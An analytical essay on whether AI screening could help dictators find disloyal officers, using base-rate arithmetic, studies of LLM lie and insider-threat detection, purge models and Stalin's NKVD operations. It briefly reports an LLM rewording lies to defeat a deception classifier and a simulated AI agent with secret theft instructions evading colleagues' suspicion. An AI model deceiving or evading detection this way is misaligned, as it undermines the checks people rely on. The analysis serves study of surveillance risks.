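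Markowitz and Levine also instructed the models to apply seven theories of deception. The models labeled 88% of statements as true under one theory and only 32% under another, yet overall accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%. The theories mostly moved the cutoff for labeling a statement as true and hardly improved the models' ability to separate liars from truthful people.

Programs trained to detect lies do better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 of them and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements were lies. If such a program errs equally often on lies and truths, and 1 in 1,000 statements is a lie, about 0.3% of the statements it flags are lies. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods. The literature search ended in March 2025, so newer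 models may do better, but careful human coding of statements reaches about the same accuracy. That suggests the words themselves contain only weak signs of lying. If so, more computing power would not help much.

Language models are better at inferring political attitudes. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected up to 100 recent comments from each of about 2,000 American Reddit users, half Republicans and half Democrats. They excluded comments from the two partisan communities they had used to identify each user's party. Given comments on nonpolitical topics, GPT-4o scored about 0.80 on a measure where guessing would give 0.50. If its errors fell evenly on both parties, it would detect about 80% of either party's supporters and wrongly flag about 20% of the other's.

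For a trait found in one person in a thousand, those rates give a predictive value of only 0.4%. But dislike of a ruler may be far more common. At a base rate of one in ten the predictive value would be 31%, and at one in two it would be 80%. The Reddit users were also open partisans in a free country, whereas an official who fears the ruler has good reason to hide his views.

*Insight-LLM* (2025) reports much better results for insider threats, with its system catching 96.8% of the threats in a version of the CERT data at a false positive rate of 4.76% and a predictive value of 96%. Those three numbers can all be correct only if more than half of the test cases were threats. If only 1 in 1,000 cases were a threat, the same system's predictive value would be about 2%.

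*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) gave ten language models 51 days of messages, logins and file transfers from a simulated company. The main test included two insiders, one disgruntled and one stealing data, among 48 innocent employees. All ten models caught both insiders. In records from before any misconduct began, most models wrongly flagged one of the 48 innocent employees, but one model flagged 39.

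| Task | Detection rate | False positive rate | Base rate in the test | Predictive value in the test | Predictive value at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in written statements (Markowitz and Levine) | 44% | 38% | 41% | 44% | 0.12% |
| Party leaning (Lee and colleagues), if errors are even | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Threats in simulated logs (*Insight-LLM*) | 97% | 4.8% | about 56% | 96% | 2% |
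| Insiders in a simulated company (Flynt), most models | 100% | 2% | 4% | 67% | 4.6% |

The models do better when misconduct leaves traces in several places than when they have only someone's words to judge, but none of these results comes near a likelihood ratio of 999.

One study did make threats rare in its test data. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) mixed 4 threat logs with 381 normal ones. GPT-4o raised false alarms on 44.5% of the normal logs, and only 2.3% of the logs it flagged were threats.

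Flynt's simulation also gives a small example of models making the same error. The data thief phoned a colleague, Chris, tricked him and then logged in to his account. Eight of the ten models noticed the strange login and named Chris as a suspect in their final verdicts. The other two cleared him because the login came from an unfamiliar device while Chris was working normally on his own device. All ten had the evidence that exonerated him, so in this case better reasoning removed a false positive without any new data.

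Those two models accused nobody wrongly in their final verdicts, but a test with 48 innocent people is too small to show that a system is accurate enough to screen an army. A system that wrongly flags 6% of innocent people would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 48. A developer would need to test about 3,000 innocent people without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000.

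### Nobody knows who the traitors were

A developer needs people known to be innocent to run that test, and people known to be guilty to measure the detection rate. Researchers who study lying struggle to establish who lied even in peaceful conditions. Loconte and colleagues found that only 36 of 289 reports used statements that anyone could fully verify. In about a quarter of the reports, researchers inferred who had lied from indirect signs such as court decisions or other people's impressions.

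A dictatorship's records are likely to be worse. Its files may list many people as traitors because they confessed under torture, and they list every uncaught plotter as loyal. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that officials distort the data to please their superiors, hiding trouble when the central government wants stability and exaggerating threats when it wants vigilance.

Suppose a regime has punished 1,000 officers as traitors, of whom only 100 had done anything against it. A system that learned to reproduce those decisions perfectly would score 100% against the regime's records, but nine in ten of the people it flagged would be innocent, because it would have learned whom the security service tends to arrest. If interrogators then forced confessions from the officers it flagged, the regime would file those confessions as further proof that the system was accurate.

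Much research on insider threats uses simulations to avoid the problem, since the programmer decides who is guilty. But nobody knows how closely real traitors resemble the invented ones.

More capable AI could ease this limit where disloyalty means something a person did. It could check old cases by comparing confessions with travel and bank records, and pick out the accusations that cannot be true. A ruler could then train the screening system on a smaller but more accurate set of examples. But he would have to let the AI contradict his own security service, and AI cannot recover facts that nobody recorded.

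### People who know they are scored

Once officers know that a system scores them, they change what they write and do. Anastasopoulos and Lian invoke Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. People adopt coded language, leave their phones at home or talk in person, so a model trained on last year's behaviour becomes unreliable this year.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, measured how often rewording a statement can defeat a lie classifier that was right 78% of the time on the original wording. They gave people and a language model statements that the classifier had labelled correctly and with confidence, and up to ten attempts to reword each one without changing its meaning. People got 53% of the lies past the classifier, while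 the language model got 91% past it and usually reached its best result in two or three attempts.

The attackers saw the classifier's score after every attempt. A plotting officer normally would not, but one with a friend in the screening office might, and anybody can download the language model used in the experiment. If concealment pushes the detection rate below the false positive rate, a flag becomes evidence of loyalty, because loyal officers are then flagged more often than disloyal ones.

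Careful behaviour may fool colleagues too. *HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) simulated a company staffed by 100 AI agents, one of which had secret instructions to steal information. When that agent was also told to be cautious and unremarkable, its colleagues suspected it less than they suspected a randomly chosen innocent agent, the opposite of what Ferrel had predicted. The agents ran on a small model and their communication did not resemble real office email, so Ferrel does not claim that the result applies to real organisations. If it did, a regime that included informers' suspicions in its scores would be less likely to catch the most careful traitors.

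Conduct is harder to hide than tone. The data thief in Flynt's simulation wrote deliberately neutral messages, and two of the ten models missed that concealment, but all ten still caught him through his file copying, his odd logins and an email to a private address. A plotter has to meet people, move money or give instructions at some point. More capable AI could connect the traces of these actions across many sources, making concealment harder, but it could also advise the plotter on how to avoid leaving them. The regime can see everyone's records, while the plotter needs to look ordinary to only one system, and it is unclear which advantage matters more.

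Loyal people adapt as well. If officers learn that gloomy messages lower their scores, the loyal and the disloyal will both write cheerful ones, and the ruler will learn little about their loyalty from the messages.

### Intentions that nobody has formed yet

None of the models in Flynt's test flagged an insider before the misconduct began. They could hardly have done so, because the simulated insiders behaved normally until then. Real insiders may show earlier signs, such as debts, grievances or a missed promotion, but so do many loyal officers. The National Research Council similarly questioned whether past drug use, or lying about it, predicts future spying when screening job applicants.

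If half of all future defectors had serious debts and so did 10% of loyal officers, debt would have a likelihood ratio of 5. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an officer in debt would have a 0.5% chance of defecting. Better AI could combine many such hints and predict defection considerably more accurately. But no amount of data about an officer would settle whether he joins a coup, because that may also depend on what he expects his comrades to do.

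Suppose a perfect forecaster, with access to every record in the country, identified 100 officers who would each have a 5% chance of joining a plot if invited. On average, five would join if all were invited, so flagging all 100 would mean accusing about 95 who would have refused. The forecaster could not narrow the list to those five because they have not yet decided.

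## Do false positives stop a ruler who accepts punishing the innocent?

A ruler who knew that about five of those 100 officers would join a plot could dismiss all 100. That makes sense for him if five plotters would hurt him more than 95 wrongful dismissals would. Anastasopoulos and Lian think such errors constrain every dictator who relies on AI, a problem they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

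### The calibration dilemma

If a regime sets a low cutoff, it punishes many innocent people. They and their families come to resent it, the police have more false alarms than they can handle, and everyone else learns that obedience won't protect them. If it sets a high cutoff, real opponents stay free and learn to organise in ways the system misses, while the ruler mistakes the lack of alerts for safety.

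The argument is strongest when each remedy makes the other problem worse. Punishing innocent people can turn them into real opponents, which gives the regime more threats to find. Stopping opponents early can make the remaining ones harder to detect. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that protest becomes less predictable when a regime tries to prevent it. Purges might have a similar effect if they catch the careless plotters and leave the careful ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to alternate between the two errors, tightening control around sensitive dates and loosening it after a backlash.

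Their main example is China's health codes. Under the zero-Covid policy, each person had a green, yellow or red code, and a change of colour could stop someone from travelling, entering public places or leaving home. Some people had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. That October, banners on a Beijing bridge attacked the surveillance state and the "dictator", and in November people in several cities protested with blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the rules since the pandemic began. The authorities also detained or pressured some protesters.

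The case shows that a government can provoke a revolt by restricting a whole population, but it is weaker evidence about errors in identifying enemies. The codes were meant to track infection, not loyalty. The officials in Henan did not misidentify anyone, since they apparently knew whose codes they were changing and why. The Chinese leadership gave up a policy because of the backlash but stayed in power.

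Iran, another of Anastasopoulos and Lian's examples, applies even less well to a ruthless ruler. Street cameras did not stop women from defying the dress code or millions of people from protesting in January 2026. But the regime survived by using extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people. Zhukov (2023) argues that moderate repression provokes more resistance, but extreme repression, past a tipping point, can suppress it. If so, a backlash may deter a half-hearted dictator more than one who is prepared to go further.

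All this evidence concerns whole populations. A 1% false positive rate means ten million wrongful accusations among a billion people, but only about 1,000 among 100,000 army officers. A thousand officers are too few to stage mass protests in every large city, and the ruler can replace them. But they have weapons, colleagues and skills he needs, so wronging them may still hurt him. Under the calibration dilemma, he must choose between two kinds of error, but the choice may be easy if he fears one far more than the other.

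### The ruler's decision rule

Suppose that removing a loyal officer leaves the ruler worse off by an amount w, compared with keeping him. Keeping a disloyal officer leaves the ruler worse off by m, compared with removing him. If an officer has a probability p of being disloyal, removing him has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w, and keeping him has an expected cost of p × m. Removal is the cheaper choice when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × w, which is the same as

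p > w / (w + m).

The right-hand side is the threshold that an officer's probability of disloyalty must exceed before the ruler removes him. If the ruler considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls as he becomes more afraid of missing a traitor.

The rule comes from the theory of criminal trials, where the law professor John Kaplan used it in 1968. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) applies a version of it to judges. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a judge should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

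Günther argues that a just judge must always require a probability of guilt above 50% to convict, because a false conviction adds undeserved punishment to the injustice of a wrong verdict. This result depends on leaving out any benefit from deterring crime or locking up dangerous people. A ruler concerned only with survival counts the danger and ignores the injustice, so his threshold can fall below 50%.

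Some officials have reversed Blackstone's maxim. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) quotes Nikolai Yezhov, who ran Stalin's secret police at the height of the terror, as telling his officials that ten innocent people should suffer sooner than one spy get away. Yezhov may not have coined the reversed maxim. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997) attributes versions of it to the German chancellor Bismarck and to Feliks Dzerzhinsky, the founder of the Soviet secret police, and credits Yezhov only with the proverb that woodchips fly when you cut down a forest. A ten-to-one ratio in this direction sets the bar for punishment at a 1/11, or 9%, probability of guilt.

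Other sayings imply an even lower bar. Gregory and colleagues also quote Stalin as saying that killing suspected enemies in the party served its purpose even if only 5% of the dead were real enemies, or 19 innocent deaths for each enemy killed. According to the Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio*, Communists in Jiangxi, China, said in the 1930s that it was better to kill a hundred innocent people than to let one guilty person go free, which implies a bar of about 1%. Slogans are a poor guide to what anyone would really have accepted, but they provide numbers for applying the rule.

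A sensible ruler would also set different thresholds for different jobs. Volokh quotes the English judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who objected to Blackstone that everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing. The same score might justify removing a commander of the palace guard, who could kill the ruler if disloyal, but not an accountant in a remote garrison, who probably could not.

### Pricing the polygraph list

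In the National Research Council's example of 10,000 employees, the low cutoff flagged 8 spies and 1,598 loyal people, or about 200 loyal people for every spy. The ruler therefore gains from removing all 1,606 only if a missed spy would harm him more than about 200 wrongful removals would.

The next table shows the ruler's net gain from removing everyone flagged at each cutoff, counting each wrongful removal as a loss of one unit. At Yezhov's ratio, for example, he gains 8 × 10 = 80 units at the low cutoff but loses 1,598.

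| Cutoff | Missed spy costs 10 | Missed spy costs 100 | Missed spy costs 200 | Missed spy costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (8 spies, 1,598 loyal) | −1,518 | −798 | +2 | +6,402 |
| Middle (5 spies, 340 loyal) | −290 | +160 | +660 | +4,660 |
| High (2 spies, 39 loyal) | −19 | +161 | +361 | +1,961 |

Even the shortest list, on which 4.9% of the people are spies, is not worth acting on at Yezhov's ratio. False positives would therefore restrain a ruler who really held Yezhov's view and knew how rare spies were, even though that view sounds merciless. The same list almost meets Stalin's 5% standard.

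A ruler who considers missing one spy as bad as removing 200 loyal people breaks even by removing all 1,606 people flagged at the low cutoff, but he does much better with the middle cutoff. The low cutoff flags an average of 200 loyal people per spy, while moving to it from the middle cutoff adds 3 spies and 1,258 loyal employees, or about 419 loyal people for each extra spy.

The last person on the list is even less likely to be a spy. To estimate how much less likely, suppose that the scores of spies and of loyal employees each follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with different averages but the same standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The National Research Council used this model to estimate polygraph accuracy from limited data. At the low cutoff, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees score higher, so the cutoff is 0.84 standard deviations below the spies' average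 and 0.99 above the loyal employees' average.

The height of a bell curve at a distance z from its average is proportional to e^(−z²/2). The spies' curve is therefore higher at the cutoff by a factor of

e^((0.99² − 0.84²)/2) ≈ 1.15.

A spy is thus only 1.15 times as likely as a loyal person to score exactly at the cutoff. For a person with that score, the odds of being a spy rise from 1:999 to 1.15:999, so the probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 870. The ruler has learned almost nothing from the score.

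The low cutoff is therefore the ruler's best choice only if he would accept about 870 wrongful removals to catch one more spy. If he would accept 1,000, he could justify removing all 10,000 employees without testing anyone. The rule is incomplete because it counts every dismissal as equally harmful, although dismissing the last employee would do more harm than dismissing the first.

False positives that deter a ruler from imprisoning officers may not deter him from transferring them, because he can act on weaker evidence when the punishment is mild. Suppose that moving a loyal officer to a desk job does the ruler a twentieth as much harm as dismissing him, but makes a disloyal officer just as harmless. A ruler who would accept only ten wrongful dismissals per traitor would then accept 200 wrongful transfers. He could move all 1,606 people on the longest list, and the benefit to him would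 roughly equal the harm.

### Believing there are more traitors than there are

Yezhov's ratio would justify removing all 1,606 people if the ruler thought spies were more common. A flag at the low cutoff multiplies the odds of guilt by 5, so the odds before the test must be 1:50 to reach Yezhov's ratio of 1:10. The ruler would have to believe that about 2% of his staff were spies, when the true figure in the example is 0.1%.

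In the odds form, he removes a flagged person when

odds before the flag × (d / f) > w / m.

Multiplying the ruler's estimate of the odds by 20 has the same effect as multiplying m by 20. A ruler who greatly overestimates the number of traitors will therefore draw up the same list as one who has the number right but cares much less about innocent people. A rumour of a plot, or a security chief who benefits from the ruler's fear, can raise a fairly cautious ruler's estimate enough to make him act as a ruthless ruler would.

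The ruler is unlikely to learn from the length of the list that he has overestimated the number of spies. If 2% of the 10,000 employees were spies, the system would flag about 1,728 people. It flags 1,606, but a false positive rate of about 15% instead of 16% would explain the difference, and his security service can hardly measure the rate that precisely.

### Why a rational dictator might knowingly kill innocent people

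The decision rule treats each officer separately, but a hesitant colonel may be harmless alone and dangerous if enough others feel the same way. In the model by Gregory and colleagues, the population contains enemies of the regime and "passive" citizens who can live with it, and the ruler falls if the share of enemies exceeds a certain threshold. He knows how many enemies there are but not who they are. His secret police label each person an enemy or a passive citizen, and the label is right with the same probability for both groups.

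Write b for the enemies' share of the population and L for the highest share the ruler can survive. Let v be the predictive value of the enemy label. If he removes a share E of the population, choosing only people with the enemy label, the enemies left are b − v × E, out of a remaining population of 1 − E. He removes just enough people to bring the enemies' share down to L, so

E = (b − L) / (v − L).

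Suppose a ruler has a staff of 100,000, of whom 10% are enemies, and he can survive as long as no more than 5% are. The number of people he must remove depends on how often the screening labels them correctly.

| Labels that are right | People removed | Enemies among them | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32,076 | 6,604 | 25,472 |
| 80% | 19,403 | 5,970 | 13,433 |
| 90% | 11,112 | 5,556 | 5,556 |
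| 99% | 5,769 | 5,288 | 481 |
| 100% | 5,263 | 5,263 | 0 |

With labels that are 90% right, the ruler removes more people than there are enemies on the staff, and he knows that half of those he removes are innocent. He accepts this because he cannot tell the innocent from the enemies and would lose power if he spared them all. The central claim of *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) is that a rational dictator with poor information about his enemies will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies.

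A less secure ruler has to remove more people. If he could survive only 2% of those remaining being enemies, instead of 5%, he would have to remove 16,667 people using labels that are 90% right. If he could survive 10%, he would have no reason to remove anyone. If the labels were less than about 68% accurate, removing everyone labelled an enemy would still leave more than the 5% he could survive.

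The same formula shows that rare disloyalty need not make a purge impractical. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a staff of 100,000 are plotting, and the ruler wants to halve that proportion. If labels are right 99% of the time, he has to remove about 558 people, 508 of them innocent. The predictive value is only 9%, but he loses just over half of one percent of his staff, which a frightened ruler may find acceptable.

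Sonin (2008), in *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns*, acknowledges that Stalin's three campaigns of mass repression are consistent with the model but do not prove it. Other explanations could easily fit too, since there are only three cases from one country and no direct measure of how many enemies Stalin thought he had. The campaigns were also directed at ordinary citizens, and Gregory and colleagues explicitly set aside the purge of the party elite. Extending their reasoning to officers and officials seems reasonable, since a ruler has at least as much to fear from his own guards as from farmers, but an army depends more on scarce skills than farming does.

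The model's most questionable assumption is that repression does not change the number of enemies. Gregory and colleagues recognise that repression could frighten people into obedience or drive them into opposition. They point out that Stalin carried out his mass operations in secret, which suggests he worried about making new enemies.

In the example with labels that are 90% right, the purge leaves 4,444 enemies among 88,888 people. If every wrongful removal turned one loyal colleague into an enemy, there would be 10,000 enemies, as many as before the purge. Because the staff would be smaller, their share would have risen from 10% to more than 11%. The purge would make the ruler less safe than doing nothing if each wrongful removal created more than about 0.8 new enemies on average.

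This is the most persuasive version of the calibration dilemma, because false positives defeat the ruler's own purpose by creating new enemies. But more accurate labels weaken it considerably. If the labels are right 99% of the time, each wrongful removal would have to create nearly ten new enemies for the purge to leave him worse off.

### Repression that does not aim at anyone

Rulers sometimes punish people with little effort to separate opponents from supporters. *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression*, a Journal of Politics paper by Emory University political scientist Jessica Sun, explains why this might work. In Sun's model, civilians differ in how much they dislike the government. Some have shown their hostility, perhaps by criticising officials online, but have not yet organised. The government can target these opponents, repress civilians at random, or do both.

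Targeted repression makes opposition more dangerous, which gives hostile people a reason to stay at home. Random repression cannot work this way, because someone who stays at home is in as much danger as someone who joins the opposition. It works by making the victims' assets and business available to others. If the government arrests a businessman, others may get his land or contracts. People who had no part in the arrest, and may even be appalled by it, then have better economic opportunities and less reason to risk them by joining the opposition.

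Sun's argument concerns civilians in a regime short of money, but it might also apply to an army. When a general is removed, a colonel gets his command, a major gets the colonel's, and several people below them move up. A ruler who cannot afford to raise salaries can still reward officers by creating vacancies. If a vacancy is worth more to him than the loyal officer who filled the post, w is negative, and under the decision rule he should remove that officer whatever the test shows. A false positive would then be a small benefit to him.

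That is unlikely to hold for a large purge. The first vacancies may go to able and grateful people, but later ones will go to people with less experience, and those who gain a post may fear losing it in the same way. Random punishment also weakens the reward for loyalty, since a loyal officer is no safer than a disloyal one. Sun's model makes it plausible that a ruler would tolerate or even welcome some false positives, but it does not follow that more are always better for him.

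Sun also finds that targeted and random repression can reinforce each other, so that under some conditions a government does best to increase both when targeting becomes cheaper. Civilians face the greatest danger from a regime that can identify its opponents cheaply but has too little money to buy support. AI would make identification cheaper, so by Sun's reasoning it could increase the repression of people the regime has no reason to suspect.

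### Would better screening mean fewer victims?

A more accurate system gives the ruler less reason to punish innocent people, even if the ruler only cares about not wasting staff. In the model by Gregory and colleagues, better information always reduces the number of people removed once a ruler has decided to repress. In the example, raising the accuracy of the labels from 70% to 99% cuts the number of innocent victims from 25,472 to 481.

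Even a poor screening test can save people whom a ruler would otherwise have removed without any evidence. Suppose he uses Yezhov's ratio and believes that 10% of his officers are traitors. Every officer then exceeds his 9% threshold for removal before taking a test. If an officer passes the polygraph at the low cutoff, the estimated chance that he is a traitor falls to about 2.6%, and he keeps his job.

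But many rulers do not purge at random, and weak evidence may partly restrain them. Consider an army of 100,000 officers, 100 of them disloyal, and two rulers who both know these numbers. One would accept 10 wrongful removals for each traitor caught, and the other would accept 1,000. Each sets the cutoff that suits him best. If scores follow the two bell curves, the results depend on the accuracy index as follows.

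| Accuracy index | Loyal officers removed at 10 to 1 | Traitors removed at 10 to 1 | Loyal officers removed at 1,000 to 1 | Traitors removed at 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 27,600 | 72 |
| 0.90 | 28 | 5 | 18,200 | 82 |
| 0.95 | 84 | 21 | 12,200 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 116 | 60 | 5,000 | 95 |
| 0.999 | 60 | 87 | 1,400 | 99 |

For the ruler who would accept 1,000, every improvement in accuracy spares loyal officers. For the one who would accept 10, the number of innocent victims first rises and then falls. When the index is 0.80, hardly any score is high enough for him to act on, so he removes nobody. As the system improves, he starts to act on some scores and removes loyal officers who happen to look very suspicious along with the traitors. The system clears most of those loyal officers only when the index is above about 0.99.

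The exact numbers depend on the far ends of the bell curves, where real scores may be quite different. The pattern is more reliable, because a cautious ruler won't act until the evidence is convincing. Language models that infer people's political leanings reach about 0.80. If systems for finding traitors are about as good, a cautious ruler is near the start of the rise, and the next improvements would be worse for his loyal officers.

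Gregory and colleagues find a similar effect in the choice between repression and sharing power. Better information makes repression more attractive, because the ruler can make himself safe by removing fewer people. Suppose the ruler in their model would hold elections rather than remove more than 15,000 of his staff. With labels that are right 80% of the time, he would need to remove 19,403, so he holds elections and removes nobody. At 90%, he needs to remove only 11,112, so he carries out the purge, and 5,556 of the people he removes are innocent.

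Smaller purges can do more total harm if they happen more often. If better screening halves the number of innocent people removed each time but the ruler purges three times as often, the total rises by half. None of these models predicts how often he would purge. Cheap, continuous scoring would remove one reason to wait, since he would no longer need a large investigation before each purge.

Accurate identification does not necessarily protect people, as the Soviet "national operations" that began in 1937 show. The secret police selected Poles, Germans and others by nationality, which internal passports recorded. Gregory and colleagues treat identification in these operations as nearly perfect, but the police still executed or imprisoned hundreds of thousands of people. In their words, "Guilt was in the fact of ethnicity, not in actions." Few victims were false positives by the regime's definition,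 though most had probably done nothing against the regime. An AI system that accurately found every officer with relatives abroad could do the same kind of harm.

A ruler acts on the accuracy he believes a system has. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that private vendors may overstate the reliability of what they sell to governments. Suppose a vendor promises that 90% of its labels are right, but only 70% are. The ruler removes 11,112 people, expecting half of them to be enemies. But about 8,800 are innocent, and nearly 9% of the remaining staff are enemies, well above the 5% he can survive. His one clue would be that the system labelled 34,000 people enemies when he expected 18,000. He could conclude either that the vendor had misled him or that he had far more enemies than he thought.

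## What did Stalin's purges show about acting on weak evidence?

In 1937 and 1938 the NKVD, Stalin's secret police, screened Soviet citizens and army officers on a huge scale without software, using card files, denunciations and confessions. Its head, Yezhov, told NKVD officers in advance that innocent people would die. Historians have since read many of the NKVD's own figures, which show in unusual detail how the regime acted on weak evidence.

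### How the NKVD chose its victims

On 2 July 1937 the Politburo, the party's top committee, told regional officials to register criminals and former kulaks (peasants the regime had dispossessed for being too rich) who had come home after serving their sentences. The officials had five days to report how many of these people they would shoot and how many they would imprison. *The Great Terror*, a chapter of Jansen and Petrov's (2002) biography of Yezhov, reports that Sergei Mironov, the NKVD chief in Western Siberia, proposed shooting 10,924 people and imprisoning about 15,000.

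Yezhov adjusted the regions' figures and on 30 July issued Order No. 00447, which set each region a limit for executions and another for sentences of eight to ten years in a camp or prison. *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023) lists members of banned parties, former tsarist officials, clergy and horse thieves among the targets. Each file had to contain a questionnaire, police records, an interrogation report and a short indictment, but investigators were to work in a "swift and simplified manner". The file then went to a troika, a panel that usually consisted of the regional NKVD chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor. Gregory and colleagues note that the troikas had instructions to approve the local NKVD group's recommended sentences without trying the cases.

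NeMoskva (2025), a Russian news site, reports that the troika in Omsk passed 937 death sentences in one day. If its members worked for twelve hours, they spent about 46 seconds on each. Most files held no evidence of guilt, though some contained a letter from a friend abroad or a calendar with the Tsar's portrait.

Yezhov allowed interrogators to use "physical methods", and prisoners under torture denounced other people. If torture makes innocent people confess as readily as guilty ones, a confession has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence of guilt. But the police can still arrest the people a prisoner names. If every prisoner names two new people and the police arrest both, the total grows from one prisoner to 2,047 after ten rounds, whether or not there is a plot.

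Gregory and colleagues give the totals for Order 00447 from NKVD records.

| | Executions | Camp or prison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the original order | 75,950 | 193,000 | 268,950 |
| Increases that the Politburo approved | 150,500 | 33,250 | 183,750 |
| Increases that the NKVD approved alone | 129,655 | 170,960 | 300,615 |
| Sentences actually passed | 386,798 | 380,599 | 767,397 |

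The troikas condemned five times as many people to death as the original order allowed. The Politburo itself approved 150,500 extra executions, so local zeal cannot explain all of the excess. The national operations, which had no central limits, added about 250,000 executions and 100,000 prison sentences. Whitewood (2015), in *The Purge of the Red Army and the Soviet Mass Operations, 1937–38*, puts the total for all the mass operations at about 1.15 million sentences, including 683,000 executions.

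### What a quota does to the arithmetic

A system with a fixed cutoff flags more people when there are more enemies, while a quota flags the same number regardless. Suppose a region has a million people and a quota of 3,500, Omsk's original limit. The table compares this quota with a hypothetical fixed-cutoff system that catches 80% of enemies and wrongly flags one loyal person in a thousand.

| Real enemies in the region | People flagged with a fixed cutoff | People arrested under the quota | Highest possible predictive value under the quota |
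|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,080 | 3,500 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1,799 | 3,500 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 8,990 | 3,500 | 100% |

The last column assumes that the police can rank every real enemy above every innocent person. Even so, if there are only 100 enemies, at least 3,400 of the people arrested are innocent, because the police must arrest 3,500 people. Better evidence cannot bring the number of innocent people arrested below 3,400 unless the police are also allowed to stop early.

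The order let regional NKVD chiefs arrest fewer people than their limits and required them to ask before arresting more, but their incentives favored more arrests. According to Mironov's later testimony, Yezhov threatened chiefs who moved too slowly. Another chief remembered his colleagues trying to outdo one another with enormous numbers. Both men were under arrest when they said this and may have been shifting blame, but either account would explain why Western Siberia exceeded its limit. That limit was 17,000 people, including 5,000 to be executed. By early October the NKVD there had arrested more than 25,000, and the troika had sentenced almost 14,000 to death. That same month Yezhov told a new regional chief that it was "better too far than not far enough" and that he could have whatever quota he needed.

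A filled quota doesn't show how many enemies there were, because the quota set the number. But a request for a higher quota looks like a discovery of more enemies. A leader who read dozens of these requests could easily conclude that the country was full of traitors, when his officials were mainly showing him how hard they were working.

The original limits were based on the NKVD's registers of people with a certain past, such as former kulaks, and many of the victims did belong to the categories in the order. But that did not mean they were plotting against the regime, and 46 seconds of paperwork was not enough to establish whether they were. Even Yezhov's ratio of ten innocent people for each spy would have required about 70,000 of the 767,397 people sentenced to be real enemies.

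### The purge of the generals

The army purge targeted the regime's own personnel. In May 1937 the NKVD arrested Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who had been deputy head of the armed forces until that month, and forced him to confess to leading a plot backed by Germany. A closed court convicted him and seven other commanders on 11 June, and all eight were executed within a day or so. Whitewood reports that the NKVD arrested 980 senior officers over the next nine days, and that by August the army's political department had received more than 10,000 letters about the supposed plot.

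*The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) traces the careers of the 1,864 officers who received the equivalent of a general's rank in 1935 and 1936, using published biographies, party questionnaires and archives. Twenty died of unrelated causes before the purge, leaving 1,844. Zakharov and Sonin count an officer as repressed if he was sentenced to death or prison or died in custody before trial, but exclude 117 others whom the NKVD arrested and later released.

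| Rank | Officers | Repressed | Not repressed | Fate unknown | Share repressed where fate is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| Army commander | 35 | 31 | 3 | 1 | 91% |
| Corps commander | 113 | 97 | 15 | 1 | 87% |
| Division commander | 455 | 274 | 166 | 15 | 62% |
| Brigade commander | 1,236 | 566 | 560 | 110 | 50% |
| All | 1,844 | 971 | 746 | 127 | 57% |

The regime executed at least 780 of these men, or 42%, although the paper's abstract says almost half. Senior men were much more likely to be executed, as one would expect if a ruler required less evidence to remove people who could do him more harm. But senior men also had more rivals and more contacts abroad, which could explain the difference too.

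Zakharov and Sonin then estimated how much each characteristic changed an officer's risk of repression if the others stayed the same. An ethnic Latvian had a 90% chance of being repressed, compared with 53% for an ethnic Russian. Jewish, Ukrainian and Belarusian officers were 14 to 20 percentage points more likely to be repressed than Russians. Having visited Germany on an official exchange added about 13 points. Veterans of the First Cavalry Army, whose former leaders were close to Stalin, were about 12 points less likely to be repressed, and military doctors and lawyers were also at lower risk.

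Until the last quarter of 1937, Latvian generals were no more likely to be arrested than Russian ones. On 30 November Yezhov ordered a nationwide operation against Latvians, and five days later the army's personnel chief called for the files of all officers of listed foreign nationalities. Arrests of Latvian generals rose sharply around the same time. Being Latvian had become grounds for suspicion, though the generals' birthplaces and service records were the same as in the spring.

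The characteristics in the study together explain only about 18% of the variation in who was repressed. The NKVD may have acted on information that the study lacks, such as informers' reports, or chance may have played a large part. No general could feel safe, since even a Russian general who was average in other respects had a 53% chance of being repressed.

### Was Stalin chasing a plot?

Zakharov and Sonin built a model of a coup spreading through a network to find out whether Stalin was responding to a known conspiracy. Each general is linked to several others. One general, chosen at random, tries to start a coup, and each general who joins has some chance of drawing in each of those he is linked to. The coup succeeds if enough generals join. The ruler can remove a fixed number of generals before it starts.

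Suppose twelve generals are arranged in a circle, each linked to four others, and the ruler can remove four of them. If he doesn't know who might plot, his best choice is to remove every third general, which makes it harder for a coup to spread wherever it begins. If he knows that a particular general is plotting, he should remove that general and the people around him, since they are the likeliest recruits. A purge based on real knowledge should therefore be more clustered than a preventive one.

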